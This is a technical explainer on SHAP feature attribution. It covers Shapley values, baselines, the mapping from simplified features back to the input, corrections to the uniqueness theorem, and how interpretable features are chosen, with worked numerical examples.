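# How SHAP depends on simplified features that can be mapped back to the input, and on the baseline for absent features

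## How SHAP turns a prediction into feature contributions

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains single outputs of a machine-learning model. Suppose a model estimates salaries from age, education and occupation, and its estimate for one person is 20,000 dollars above its average estimate. SHAP divides the 20,000 among the three features, say 12,000 to occupation, 11,000 to education and −3,000 to age. Shares can be negative, but they add up to the difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and showed that six earlier explanation techniques have the same additive form. SHAP divides the difference using the Shapley value, a much older rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might split what they earn jointly.

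The average estimate is only one possible starting point. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes two in use, the model's average output and its output on one auxiliary input. Whichever the user picks, the shares add up to the difference between that starting point and the output being explained.

A cooperative game specifies what every possible group of players would earn on its own. A machine-learning model takes a complete input and returns a number, and most models have no setting for "education unknown", so they don't define an output for every subset of features. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) therefore stress that a model is not a game by default, and that anyone who wants Shapley values must first build a game from it.

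### From a model to a game

To explain the output of a model $f$ for an input $x$, SHAP works on a *simplified input* instead of $x$ itself. The simplified input is a list of $M$ ones and zeros that records which features of $x$ are present (1) and which are absent (0). A feature may be one number in a table, one word of a text or one patch of an image. We write $z'$ for any such list and $x'$ for the list that corresponds to $x$, which in most applications is all ones.

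The model $f$ cannot run on a list of ones and zeros, so SHAP uses a *mapping* $h_x$ to turn each setting of the switches into an input that $f$ can take. The mapping has to satisfy $h_x(x') = x$, where $x'$ is the setting for $x$. The list (1, 1, 1) does not include a person's age or occupation, but $h_x$ can recover them because, as Lundberg and Lee note, it is specific to the current input, which is why it has the subscript $x$. The particular age and occupation are part of $h_x$, and the switches only determine whether they are used.

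Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, write out the simplest such rule. Choose a second input $r$ to supply the replacement values. Where a switch is on, keep the value from $x$; where it is off, take the value from $r$:

$$h_x(z') = z' \odot x + (1 - z') \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. With five features and the setting (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), the model receives $(r_1, x_2, r_3, x_4, x_5)$. The input $r$ is a *baseline*, the general name for whatever stands in for absent features. A baseline can also consist of many inputs, in which case one runs the model with each of them and averages the outputs.

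A *coalition* $S$ is the set of features present in a simplified input. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the output for that coalition. With a single baseline, $v(S) = f(h_x(z'))$, where $z'$ has ones exactly at the members of $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. Lundberg and Lee instead define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the present features, and then offer simpler substitutes because that expectation is hard to compute.

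What SHAP returns is itself a small model, the *explanation model*, which takes the switches as input:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i.$$

The number $\phi_i$ is the *attribution* of feature $i$. The constant $\phi_0$, the base value, equals $v(\emptyset)$, the output when every feature is absent. Many choices of $\phi_i$ fit this form. Lundberg and Lee require three properties, which they call local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and only the Shapley values of $v$ satisfy all three.

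### The Shapley formula

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953. The paper, which Cambridge University Press put online as *A value for n-person games* (2009), derives it from three axioms that leave only one possible division. For feature $i$ the rule gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the change in output when feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$ that lacked it. The formula takes this change for every such coalition and forms a weighted average. (Lundberg and Lee print a version that sums over coalitions already containing $i$, but with the weights for coalitions that lack it. Taken literally, its last term requires the factorial of −1.)

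The factorials come from counting the orders in which players can arrive. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lets the players arrive one at a time, with all orders equally likely. Each player collects the amount their arrival adds to the worth of the group already there, and a player's value is the average of that amount over all orders.

One of the games in that paper illustrates the procedure. Each player owns a right glove or a left glove, and a pair is worth one dollar while a single glove is worth nothing. With one right-glove owner and two left-glove owners, there are six possible orders of arrival. The right-glove owner completes a pair in every order except the two in which they arrive first, so their value is 4/6 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. A left-glove owner adds a dollar only by arriving second, directly after the right-glove owner.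 That happens in one of the six orders, so each left-glove owner's value is about 17 cents, and the three values add up to one dollar.

Each weight in the formula is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The features in $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining features in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways after it, so the weight is the product of these two numbers divided by $M!$, the total number of orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Every coalition size has the same total weight, here 1/3, so averaging the change within each size and then over the sizes gives the same result. Wang and colleagues arrange the formula this way.

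SHAP switches features on one at a time. It starts from the model's output with every feature off, ends at the output on $x$, and credits each change in output to the feature just switched on.

### A worked example

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ multiplies two numbers, so its output on $x = (2, 3)$ is 6. To explain this output, each number gets its own switch, and a number that is switched off takes its value from the baseline (1, 1). The two switches have four possible settings, so the whole game fits in a small table.

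| Features present | Simplified input | What the model receives | Output $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| both | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 6 |

If feature 1 comes on first, the output goes from 1 to 2 and then to 6, so feature 1 earns 1 and feature 2 earns 4. If feature 2 comes on first, the output goes from 1 to 3 and then to 6, and now feature 2 earns 2 and feature 1 earns 3. Averaging over the two orders gives

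$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-1) + \tfrac12(6-3) = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(3-1) + \tfrac12(6-2) = 3.$$

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies this closed form for two features to a loan decision, using gender and credit record. The attributions 2 and 3 add up to 5, the difference between the output of 6 and the starting value of 1.

It is a coincidence of this example that the attributions equal the inputs, and a closer look shows what they consist of. Under the mapping, the model receives $(1 + z'_1,\ 1 + 2z'_2)$, so its output as a function of the switches is

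$$(1 + z'_1)(1 + 2z'_2) = 1 + z'_1 + 2z'_2 + 2z'_1 z'_2.$$

Feature 1 adds 1 by itself and feature 2 adds 2 by itself. The remaining 2 appears only when both are on, and the Shapley value splits it equally, adding 1 to each feature's contribution. If the model added its inputs instead of multiplying them, there would be no joint term, and each feature would contribute the same amount in either order.

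The explanation model here, $g(z') = 1 + 2z'_1 + 3z'_2$, agrees with $f$ when both switches are off and when both are on. But with only feature 1 on, $g$ gives 3 and $f$ gives 2; with only feature 2 on, $g$ gives 4 and $f$ gives 3. A sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a product at all four settings. Feature 1 has an attribution of 2, but returning it to its baseline value would lower the output by 3, from 6 to 3. Readers who treat attributions as predictions of what happens when one feature changes will often be wrong.

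### Two choices that came before the arithmetic

The model does not require a separate switch for each number. Wang and colleagues mention the alternative of grouping features under a single switch that includes or removes them together. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ share a switch, the game has one player, with a value of 1 when the switch is off and 6 when it is on. The pair receives an attribution of 5, which is no longer divided between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This hardly matters with two inputs, but an image has thousands of pixels, and somebody has to decide which of them share a switch.

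The baseline (1, 1) was also a choice. It is convenient for a product because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but it is not part of the function $x_1 x_2$, and other baselines give different attributions for the same model and input. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes explanation with Shapley values as two steps, defining a baseline and computing the values, and observes that most work had focused on the second. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling decision in this family of methods, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

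Shapley's axioms don't determine which simplified features or baseline to use. They single out one division for a given $v$, and $v$ already depends on both choices. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that different ways of setting up the game give such different results that the uniqueness of the Shapley value is little reason to trust any particular one. That is perhaps too strong, since uniqueness still rules out other divisions once everyone agrees on the game. But two analysts can apply the formula correctly to the same model and input and report different numbers if they set up the game differently.

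### Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

Users usually encounter SHAP as software, under one of several names. These names mostly refer to different ways of keeping the computation manageable, not to different theories of explanation. A game with $M$ switches has $2^M$ coalitions, which is four in the example above but more than a billion for 30 features.

Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, works with any model. It treats the search for attributions as a regression problem: find the additive function $g$ that comes closest to $v$ across coalitions, where a coalition of size $s$ counts with weight

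$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces $g$ to match $v$ exactly at both. In the example, this fixes $\phi_0 = 1$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 5$. The other two coalitions have equal weight, so Kernel SHAP minimises $(1 - \phi_1)^2 + (2 - \phi_2)^2$ under that constraint, which again gives $\phi_1 = 2$ and $\phi_2 = 3$. With many features, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions instead of evaluating them all, so its result is an estimate. It still needs a mapping and a baseline to compute a value for each sampled coalition. Chen and colleagues classify it as filling in absent features from a set of data points, regardless of the values of the present ones.

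Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute attributions quickly. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) presented fast algorithms for these models and built them into XGBoost, a widely used tree library, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes the procedure under the name Tree SHAP. Chen and colleagues distinguish two variants. The interventional variant takes a set of baseline inputs from the user and computes exact attributions for that baseline. The path-dependent variant uses the training data recorded in the tree instead. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Because the two variants use different value functions, they can give different attributions for the same tree even when both are computed correctly.

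Exact answers are also within reach for models made of products, like the one in the example. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, study games in which each present feature multiplies the value by a fixed factor $u_i$ and each absent feature by one. They replace the sum over coalitions with a single integral,

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}(1 - t + t\,u_j)\,dt,$$

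in which $t$ is the chance that any other feature is present. With factors 2 and 3 it returns the attributions 2 and 3. On a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 features, their exact method took about five minutes per explanation. The factors themselves come from the explained input and the chosen replacement, so the integral speeds up the calculation and leaves the baseline where it was.

Deep SHAP computes contributions for small components of a neural network and passes them backwards from the output to the input, which is fast but only approximates the Shapley values. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the original version compared the explained input with a single baseline, the average of the inputs. The 2021 paper argues for computing attributions against many individual baselines and averaging the resulting attributions instead. The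 two procedures agree for a linear model but generally differ for a neural network, because the network's output on an average input need not equal its average output.

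## What SHAP's guarantees require of the mapping back to the input

Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP are all designed to compute or approximate Shapley values, and the usual argument for using Shapley values is a theorem in the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that a good explanation should have and claim that only one explanation has them all. The theorem holds for one fixed mapping $h_x$, which must return $x$ when the simplified features are set to $x'$. This is easy for a mapping that stores $x$. The first draft of the paper called the mapping invertible, which is a stronger condition than the theorem needs. Some proofs of the theorem also assume that different settings of the simplified features give different inputs, and this often fails in practice.

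### Three properties and a theorem

*Local accuracy* requires the explanation model to match the original model at the explained input:

$$f(x) = g(x') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i.$$

When $x'$ is all ones, the Shapley formula makes the attributions add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset)$. To relate this sum to the model's output $f(x)$, we also need $v(\text{all}) = f(x)$, which the condition $h_x(x') = x$ ensures.

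*Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the explained input itself get zero attribution: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$. A feature might be absent because a measurement failed, for example. Without this property, such a feature could have any attribution without changing the total, because $x'_i$ multiplies $\phi_i$ in the equation above. Lundberg and Lee need missingness to carry proofs from game theory over to explanation models. For most tables and images, though, $x'$ is all ones, so the property has no effect.

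In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) restate missingness in a form they consider equivalent and clearer: if switching a feature on or off never changes the output, its attribution is zero. The two versions differ. If a person's age equals the baseline age, the age is still present, so $x'_i = 1$ and missingness does not constrain its attribution. But switching it on or off never changes the output, so the restated property requires its attribution to be zero. Shapley values satisfy both versions.

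*Consistency* compares two models, with value functions $v$ and $v^*$, under the same mapping. If

$$v^*(S \cup \{i\}) - v^*(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \quad \text{for every coalition } S \text{ without } i,$$

then feature $i$'s attribution for the second model must be at least as large as for the first. The product $x_1 x_2$ from the worked example, at (2, 3) with baseline (1, 1), had attributions 2 and 3. Suppose a developer changes the model to $x_1 x_2 + x_1$. The outputs for the four coalitions become 2, 4, 4 and 8. Feature 1 now contributes 2 or 4, depending on the order, where it used to contribute 1 or 3, and its attribution rises from 2 to 3. Feature 2 contributes what it did before, and its attribution stays at 3.

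Older importance measures for decision trees fail this test. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* compares two small trees that score patients on fever and cough. The first gives a high score only when both symptoms are present. The second gives the same scores but adds extra points whenever there is a cough. Cough matters more in the second tree, yet the standard measures in popular packages assign it less importance there.

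Theorem 1 of the SHAP paper states that exactly one explanation model of the additive form has all three properties, and that its attributions are the Shapley values of $v$. Lundberg and Lee add that this holds "for a given simplified input mapping". The qualification matters because none of the properties compares one mapping with another. If an analyst changes the baseline of the product $x_1 x_2$ from (1, 1) to (0, 0), the four outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 6, and the attributions change from 2 and 3 to 3 and 3. Under the theorem, each pair of attributions is the only one that has all three properties for its own mapping.

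The three properties determine a unique explanation only if the base value is also fixed, because local accuracy as printed leaves it open. An explanation that sets $\phi_0 = f(x)$ and gives every feature zero has all three properties, but it doesn't show how the features contribute to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee evidently intend $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$, which they state later, next to the regression formula for Kernel SHAP.

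### Why symmetry has to be an assumption

Even with the base value fixed, the theorem is false as stated. Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 result by Young, who proved that the Shapley value is the only division satisfying three conditions. Two of them correspond to local accuracy and consistency. The third is *symmetry*, under which two players who contribute equally to every coalition receive equal shares. Lundberg and Lee leave out symmetry, arguing that consistency already implies it.

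*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a supervised bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample with two features. A bachelor thesis carries less authority than a refereed paper, but anyone can check this example by hand. The output is 0 with neither feature present, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, so each gets a Shapley value of 1.5.

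A different rule removes the features in a fixed order and assigns each one the drop in output that its removal causes. Removing feature 1 takes the output from 3 to 1, so feature 1 gets 2. Removing feature 2 then takes it from 1 to 0, so feature 2 gets 1. The attributions add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. The rule is consistent because each attribution is the feature's contribution to one coalition, so if the feature's contributions to all coalitions stay the same or grow, its attribution does too. Missingness holds because the rule gives zero to any feature absent from the explained input. The rule therefore satisfies all three properties, but its attributions are 2 and 1 instead of 1.5 and 1.5.

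*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on the SHAP paper, shows that attributions satisfy local accuracy and consistency under any weighting of the orders in which features can arrive, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to one. A single fixed order is the extreme case, in which one order has all the weight.

The comment illustrates this with a hypothetical analyst who estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19. The analyst starts at 0.10, knowing nothing about the worker. Learning only that the worker has no cough lowers the estimate to 0.05, learning only of a fever raises it to 0.20, and learning only of a positive nasal swab raises it to 0.96. With two facts, the estimate is 0.15 for no cough and a fever, 0.93 for no cough and a positive swab, and 0.99 for a fever and a positive swab. With all three, it is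 0.98. In practice people check for fever and cough before they take a swab, so an analyst might want to count only the orders in which the swab comes last. The two weightings divide the increase of 0.88 as follows.

| Finding | All six orders count equally | Only orders with the swab last |
|---|---|---|
| No cough | −0.033 | −0.050 |
| Fever | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Positive swab | 0.842 | 0.830 |

Fever gets a larger attribution in the right-hand column because there it never comes after the swab, when the estimate is already close to one and can rise only a little.

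The thesis and the comment trace the error to the same step of the proof in the SHAP paper's supplement. In that step, Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume that their attributions swap too. This assumption is justified only if the features' names cannot affect the explanation, which is at least as strong as the symmetry condition Lundberg and Lee meant to do without.

Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, and most users would probably accept it, because an analyst with no background knowledge has no reason to favour one order over another. But according to the comment, symmetry is easier to defend in profit-sharing problems, where it originated. A firm can subtract the cost of recruiting a worker from the profit, after which the order of hiring is arbitrary. In a diagnosis, an analyst cannot subtract the price of an X-ray from a probability, so the order of the tests can carry information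 that is lost when all orders are weighted equally.

### Inputs with features already missing

The formula in Theorem 1 can also give attributions with the wrong total, but only when some $x'_i = 0$. Suppose there are three simplified features and the explained input has $x' = (1, 1, 0)$. The output is 0 when no features are present, 2 when only features 1 and 2 are present, and 1 for every other combination. The explained input has only features 1 and 2 present, so $f(x) = 2$ and the attributions should add up to 2. Van Batenburg calculates that the printed formula gives attributions of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1.

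That formula also assigns its weights to the wrong coalitions, as noted above, but correcting this doesn't help here. Feature 1 can join the empty coalition, with weight 1/3, or the coalition of feature 2 alone, with weight 1/6. The other half of the weight belongs to coalitions that contain feature 3. The sum leaves those out because feature 3 is not part of the input.

The remedy is to count only the features that are there. Let $P$ be the set of features with $x'_i = 1$ and $p$ their number. For every $i$ in $P$, the corrected formula is

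$$\phi_i = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq P \\ i \in S}} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(p-|S|)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

and every other feature gets zero. In the example, features 1 and 2 now receive 1 each, and the total is 2.

Symmetry needs the same restriction, or it can contradict missingness. Suppose two features each add 1 to any coalition, and the explained input has only the first, so that $x' = (1, 0)$ and $f(x) = 1$. Missingness gives feature 2 an attribution of zero. Unrestricted symmetry then gives feature 1 zero as well, so the attributions sum to 0 even though the output is 1. Symmetry should therefore only compare features in $P$. Consistency should also be limited to coalitions inside $P$, since the others contain features that the explained input lacks.

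With these changes, the thesis proves that exactly one explanation has all four properties and that the corrected formula gives it. One line of the proof mistakenly writes the total as the output with all switches on minus the output with all switches off. The first term should be the output for $P$. The proof's coefficients are correct for $P$, so the error doesn't affect the result.

In effect, the corrected formula deletes the switches of missing features and explains the input with only the remaining switches. The thesis shows that one can always do this without changing the attributions, so the rest of this section takes $x'$ to be all ones.

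### What "invertible" meant in the first draft

In their draft of May 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced simplified inputs through an "invertible mapping" $x' = h_x(x)$ from the model's input to the switches. To evaluate a coalition, they had to invert this mapping and compute $f(h_x^{-1}(z'))$. In the final version, from the end of that year, they replaced it with a mapping from the switches to the model's input, $x = h_x(x')$, and dropped the word "invertible".

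The revision left one inverse in place. Theorem 2, the regression result behind Kernel SHAP, still measures the error of the explanation model against $f(h_x^{-1}(z'))$. Since $h_x$ now maps simplified inputs to model inputs, its inverse would have to take a model input, but $z'$ is a vector of zeros and ones. The expression should be $f(h_x(z'))$. One of the reviews that NIPS (2017) published alongside the paper points out a missing closing parenthesis in this formula, and the final version adds the parenthesis but keeps the inverse. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, by the same two researchers, also keeps the older notation, so a reader who first encounters SHAP there could easily conclude that the method needs an invertible mapping.

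The same referee considered the supplement's proof of the regression theorem incomplete. The referee understood the accompanying code to compare the two sets of attributions for particular models, when it should have compared the general coefficients. In a revised review, the referee accepted the corrections. The thesis by van Batenburg contains a full derivation, which uses the infinite weights on the empty and the full coalition to eliminate two unknowns and then solves the remaining least-squares problem exactly. In the solution, the output of each coalition $S$ containing feature $i$ enters $\phi_i$ with the coefficient $1/\bigl(|S|\binom{M}{|S|}\bigr)$, which is the Shapley weight in another form. The derivation does not use an inverse of $h_x$.

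The draft's requirement was impossible to meet if taken literally. A model with two numerical features has infinitely many possible inputs, but two switches have only four settings, so no mapping from inputs to switches can give every input its own setting. The inverse only makes sense on the much smaller set of $2^M$ versions of $x$ that one gets by switching features off, and it exists there only if those versions are all different.

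In a parenthetical note in the final version, Lundberg and Lee point out that a simplified input can contain less information than $x$ and still map back to it. This is possible because each $h_x$ is specific to one input and already holds its values. For example, a nurse aged 40 and a driver aged 25 both have the simplified input (1, 1), so that list alone can't identify either of them. But the nurse's mapping turns (1, 1) into "40" and "nurse", and the driver's turns it into "25" and "driver".

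The word "invertible" could therefore refer to any of three requirements, which are easy to confuse:

- Turning every switch on returns the original input, $h_x(x') = x$. Local accuracy depends on this.
- Different switch settings give different model inputs. Mathematicians call such a mapping *injective*.
- An encoder that turns inputs into readable features has a decoder that recovers every input exactly. This is a statement about all inputs at once, whereas $h_x$ only has to deal with one.

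SHAP's theorem does not require an exact decoder. Someone explaining a photograph through features such as "striped" or "outdoors" can keep the photograph and have $h_x$ return it when all the features are on. The condition $h_x(x') = x$ can fail only if $h_x$ returns a decoder's reconstruction instead. If it does fail, the attributions add up to the model's output on the reconstruction.

### When two switch settings give the same input

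Injectivity, the harder case, is part of the definition of $h_x$ in van Batenburg's thesis, and the uniqueness proof depends on it. Young's theorem is about rules for dividing the value of a game, but an explanation method takes in models, so the proof has to turn any given game into a model that produces it. This model outputs the value of each coalition $S$ on the input that $S$ maps to, and 0 on all other inputs. If two coalitions with different values mapped to the same input, the model would need two outputs for one input. The counterexample with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3 also needs injectivity, because its four outputs are chosen freely and some model must produce them.

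The thesis justifies assuming that $h_x$ is injective by arguing that most mappings are, since there are only $2^M$ switch settings and uncountably many possible inputs. That is true of arbitrarily chosen mappings, but SHAP users usually take a feature from $x$ when its switch is on and from the baseline $r$ when it is off. Under this rule, $h_x$ is injective only if every feature of $x$ differs from its baseline value.

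An input's features often match their baseline values. In a table of yes/no answers with "no" as the baseline, this happens for every "no" in the explained row. Lundberg and Lee describe a mapping for text in which "on" restores a word's original count and "off" sets it to zero, so if the switches cover a whole vocabulary, the switch for every word missing from the text has no effect. The thesis gives the example of a picture divided into four blocks, where switching a block off paints it black. A night photograph in which one block is already completely black would violate the definition.

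One example of the effect on the attributions is the product $x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(1, 1)$ and input $x = (2, 1)$, where the second feature equals its baseline value.

| Features present | What the model receives | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 1 |
| feature 1 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| feature 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 |

Four settings produce only two inputs, so $h_x$ has no inverse even on this small set. The Shapley formula still works without one. It gives feature 1 an attribution of 1 and feature 2 an attribution of 0, which add up to the output of 2 when combined with the base value of 1.

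Neither the SHAP paper nor the thesis shows whether these are still the *only* attributions with the required properties. The following argument comes from neither source, though it uses the thesis's theorem at the end.

If feature $i$ equals its baseline value, its switch has no effect on the output of any model. It contributes nothing to any coalition, either in an arbitrary model or in one that always outputs 0, so consistency, applied in both directions, gives it the same attribution in both. In the model that always outputs 0, all features are interchangeable, so by symmetry their attributions are equal. By local accuracy these add up to zero, so each is zero. Feature $i$ therefore gets zero in every model. The remaining features all differ from their baseline values, so the mapping restricted to their switches is injective, and the thesis's proof works unchanged for them. So the attributions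 are still unique under any rule that replaces features one by one from a fixed baseline.

It doesn't survive for every conceivable mapping. Imagine one with two switches that returns $x$ when both are on and, oddly, also when both are off, but returns two other inputs when only one is on. Call the model's outputs on those two inputs $a$ (only feature 1 on) and $b$ (only feature 2 on). Now choose any number $c \ge 0$ and set

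$$\phi_1 = c\,(a - b), \qquad \phi_2 = c\,(b - a).$$

These attributions add up to zero, as local accuracy requires when the outputs with everything on and everything off are equal. If $a = b$, both attributions are zero, so symmetry holds. Feature 1 contributes $a - f(x)$ when it comes on first and $f(x) - b$ when it comes on second. If neither contribution falls, their sum $a - b$ doesn't fall either, so $\phi_1$ is consistent. The same goes for $\phi_2$. The Shapley values correspond to $c = 1/2$, but every other $c$ has the same properties. No ordinary baseline behaves like this mapping, so the example doesn't affect everyday use of SHAP. It does mean that simply deleting the word "injective" isn't enough to make the proof general.

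*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* avoids this difficulty by stating the theorem about games from the start. In its setup, the attributions depend on a function that gives an output for every switch setting. This function can be anything, as long as its value with all switches on is $f(x)$. Young's theorem then applies directly if symmetry is one of the conditions, and nobody has to build a model for each game. This requires a somewhat stronger assumption, because the rule for computing attributions must satisfy the conditions on all games, including those that no model could produce under the mapping in use.

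### When the mapping stands for an average

Stating the theorem about games also covers the common case where no single input corresponds to a coalition, which the other formulation handles badly. When Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values, they let $h_x(z')$ be an input with blanks in place of the absent features. The model cannot produce an output for such an input, so in practice SHAP uses the average of the model's outputs over many inputs with the blanks filled in.

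In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), suppose the background dataset has two inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 3). For the empty coalition, the model runs on both, and the value is the average of the outputs 1 and 3, which is 2. With feature 1 present, the model runs on (2, 1) and (2, 3), for an average of 4. With feature 2 present, it runs on (1, 3) twice, for an average of 3. With both present, nothing needs to be filled in, and the value is 6. The attributions are 2.5 for feature 1 and 1.5 for feature 2, which add up to 4, the difference between 6 and 2.

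Asking whether $h_x$ is invertible makes little sense here, because it doesn't map the first two coalitions to a single input. The thesis's definition, under which every coalition maps to a single point in the input space, therefore doesn't strictly apply. Local accuracy still holds because it requires only $v(\text{all}) = f(x)$, and a full coalition leaves nothing to average over. The values of the other coalitions can come from one substitute input, thousands of them, or a statistical estimate.

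## Where simplified features come from, and what changes when they are drawn differently

The discussion so far assumed a fixed set of $M$ switches, but someone has to decide what each switch controls before the game can be defined. SHAP takes its way of doing this from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an earlier method that explains one output of a model by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and distinguished the features that a model uses from the *interpretable representation* in which people read the explanation.

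A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but its explanation can refer to words. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel, but its explanation can refer to super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. SHAP's simplified inputs are the same as LIME's interpretable representations, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge.

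The choice of simplified features limits which faults in a model an explanation can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. With words as the simplified features, the explanation of one post revealed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

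Their example of a failure is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Switching patches on and off cannot capture this behaviour, because the tone covers every patch. SHAP would still divide the whole difference in output among the patches, since local accuracy requires it, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had recognised an old car or a hat.

### From table columns to image frequencies

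The usual kinds of simplified features differ in who or what defines them, and in whether their values are enough to reconstruct the input.

| Simplified feature | What defines it | Do the features determine $x$ exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Column of a table, used as it is | Whoever designed the dataset | Yes |
| Range of a number, such as "age 30 to 49" | A binning rule | No, they give only the range |
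| Group of one-hot columns (one yes/no column per category) | The list of categories | Yes |
| Word or other piece of text | A rule for splitting text | Yes, if the software also stores the order |
| Image segment | A segmentation algorithm or a person | Yes, if the software also stores pixels and positions |
| Fourier mode (a wave pattern in an image) | A mathematical formula | Yes |
| Feature learned by a neural network | The training data and method | Usually only approximately |

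A "no" in the last column causes trouble only for software that works back from the features instead of storing $x$ in $h_x$.

In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) examine these choices for text, images and tables. They write that a person usually defines the procedure for creating simplified features and builds it into the explainer. Many explainers rely on defaults, such as splitting text at spaces, cutting images along visible edges and dividing numbers at quantiles. Sokol and Flach complain that researchers often reuse these defaults without asking whether they suit the problem.

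Text is the easiest case because spaces already separate the words, but an analyst still has to decide whether "not good" is one simplified feature or two. Once the splitting rule is fixed, each combination of present and absent features maps back to exactly one text, as long as the software stores the word order.

Images have no such boundaries. An algorithm that follows edges may produce segments that correspond to nothing a person would name. Sokol and Flach think that segmenting by meaning, or asking the user to do it, works better but is harder to automate. They also point out that neighbouring segments are highly correlated, so the number of segments can affect the explanation. (What to paint over a hidden segment is a separate choice.)

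Numbers are harder to turn into on/off features. LIME-style explainers often do it in two steps, both of which lose information. Suppose the prediction being explained is for a 40-year-old, and the age ranges are under 30, 30 to 49, and 50 or over. The first step replaces 40 with the range 30 to 49. The second records only whether someone is in that range, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old both count as "off".

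To convert a switch back to an age, the software has to draw one at random. For "on" it picks an age between 30 and 49. For "off" it picks one of the other ranges and then an age within it. Even with every switch on, it may therefore give the model an age of 35 when explaining a prediction for a 40-year-old, which violates $h_x(x') = x$. SHAP avoids this if its mapping stores the original age of 40, but somebody still has to choose a baseline age to define "off".

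The boundaries of the ranges matter too. Quantiles put roughly equal numbers of people in each range, regardless of the model's predictions. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, recommends placing boundaries where the predictions change, for example by fitting a decision tree. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because "off" still combines all the other ranges. If a model approves loans for people under 30 and rejects them for people over 50, a single switch for "30 to 49" is off for both groups and cannot distinguish them.

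Most users of SHAP skip these steps and use the columns of a table as they are. The mapping is then exact, but the features still depend on how someone chose to divide the data into columns. A dataset may store a purchase date in one column or in separate columns for the year, month and day of the week, and SHAP will give each column its own attribution.

Simplified features can also be computed from the input. In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image of $n$ pixels as a combination of $n$ wave patterns, ranging from uniform colour to an oscillation every two pixels. To switch a pattern off, they replace its strength with that of the same pattern in another image, transform the mixture back into pixels and run the model on the result. With every pattern on, the inverse transform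 returns the original image exactly.

They applied this to two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was trained normally, and the other was trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people barely notice but that mislead a model. The ordinary classifier relied more on fine, high-frequency patterns, and the resistant one relied mostly on large-scale structure. In one case, a perturbation changed the ordinary classifier's answer from "horse" to "ship", and they used the attributions to trace the mistake to high frequencies.

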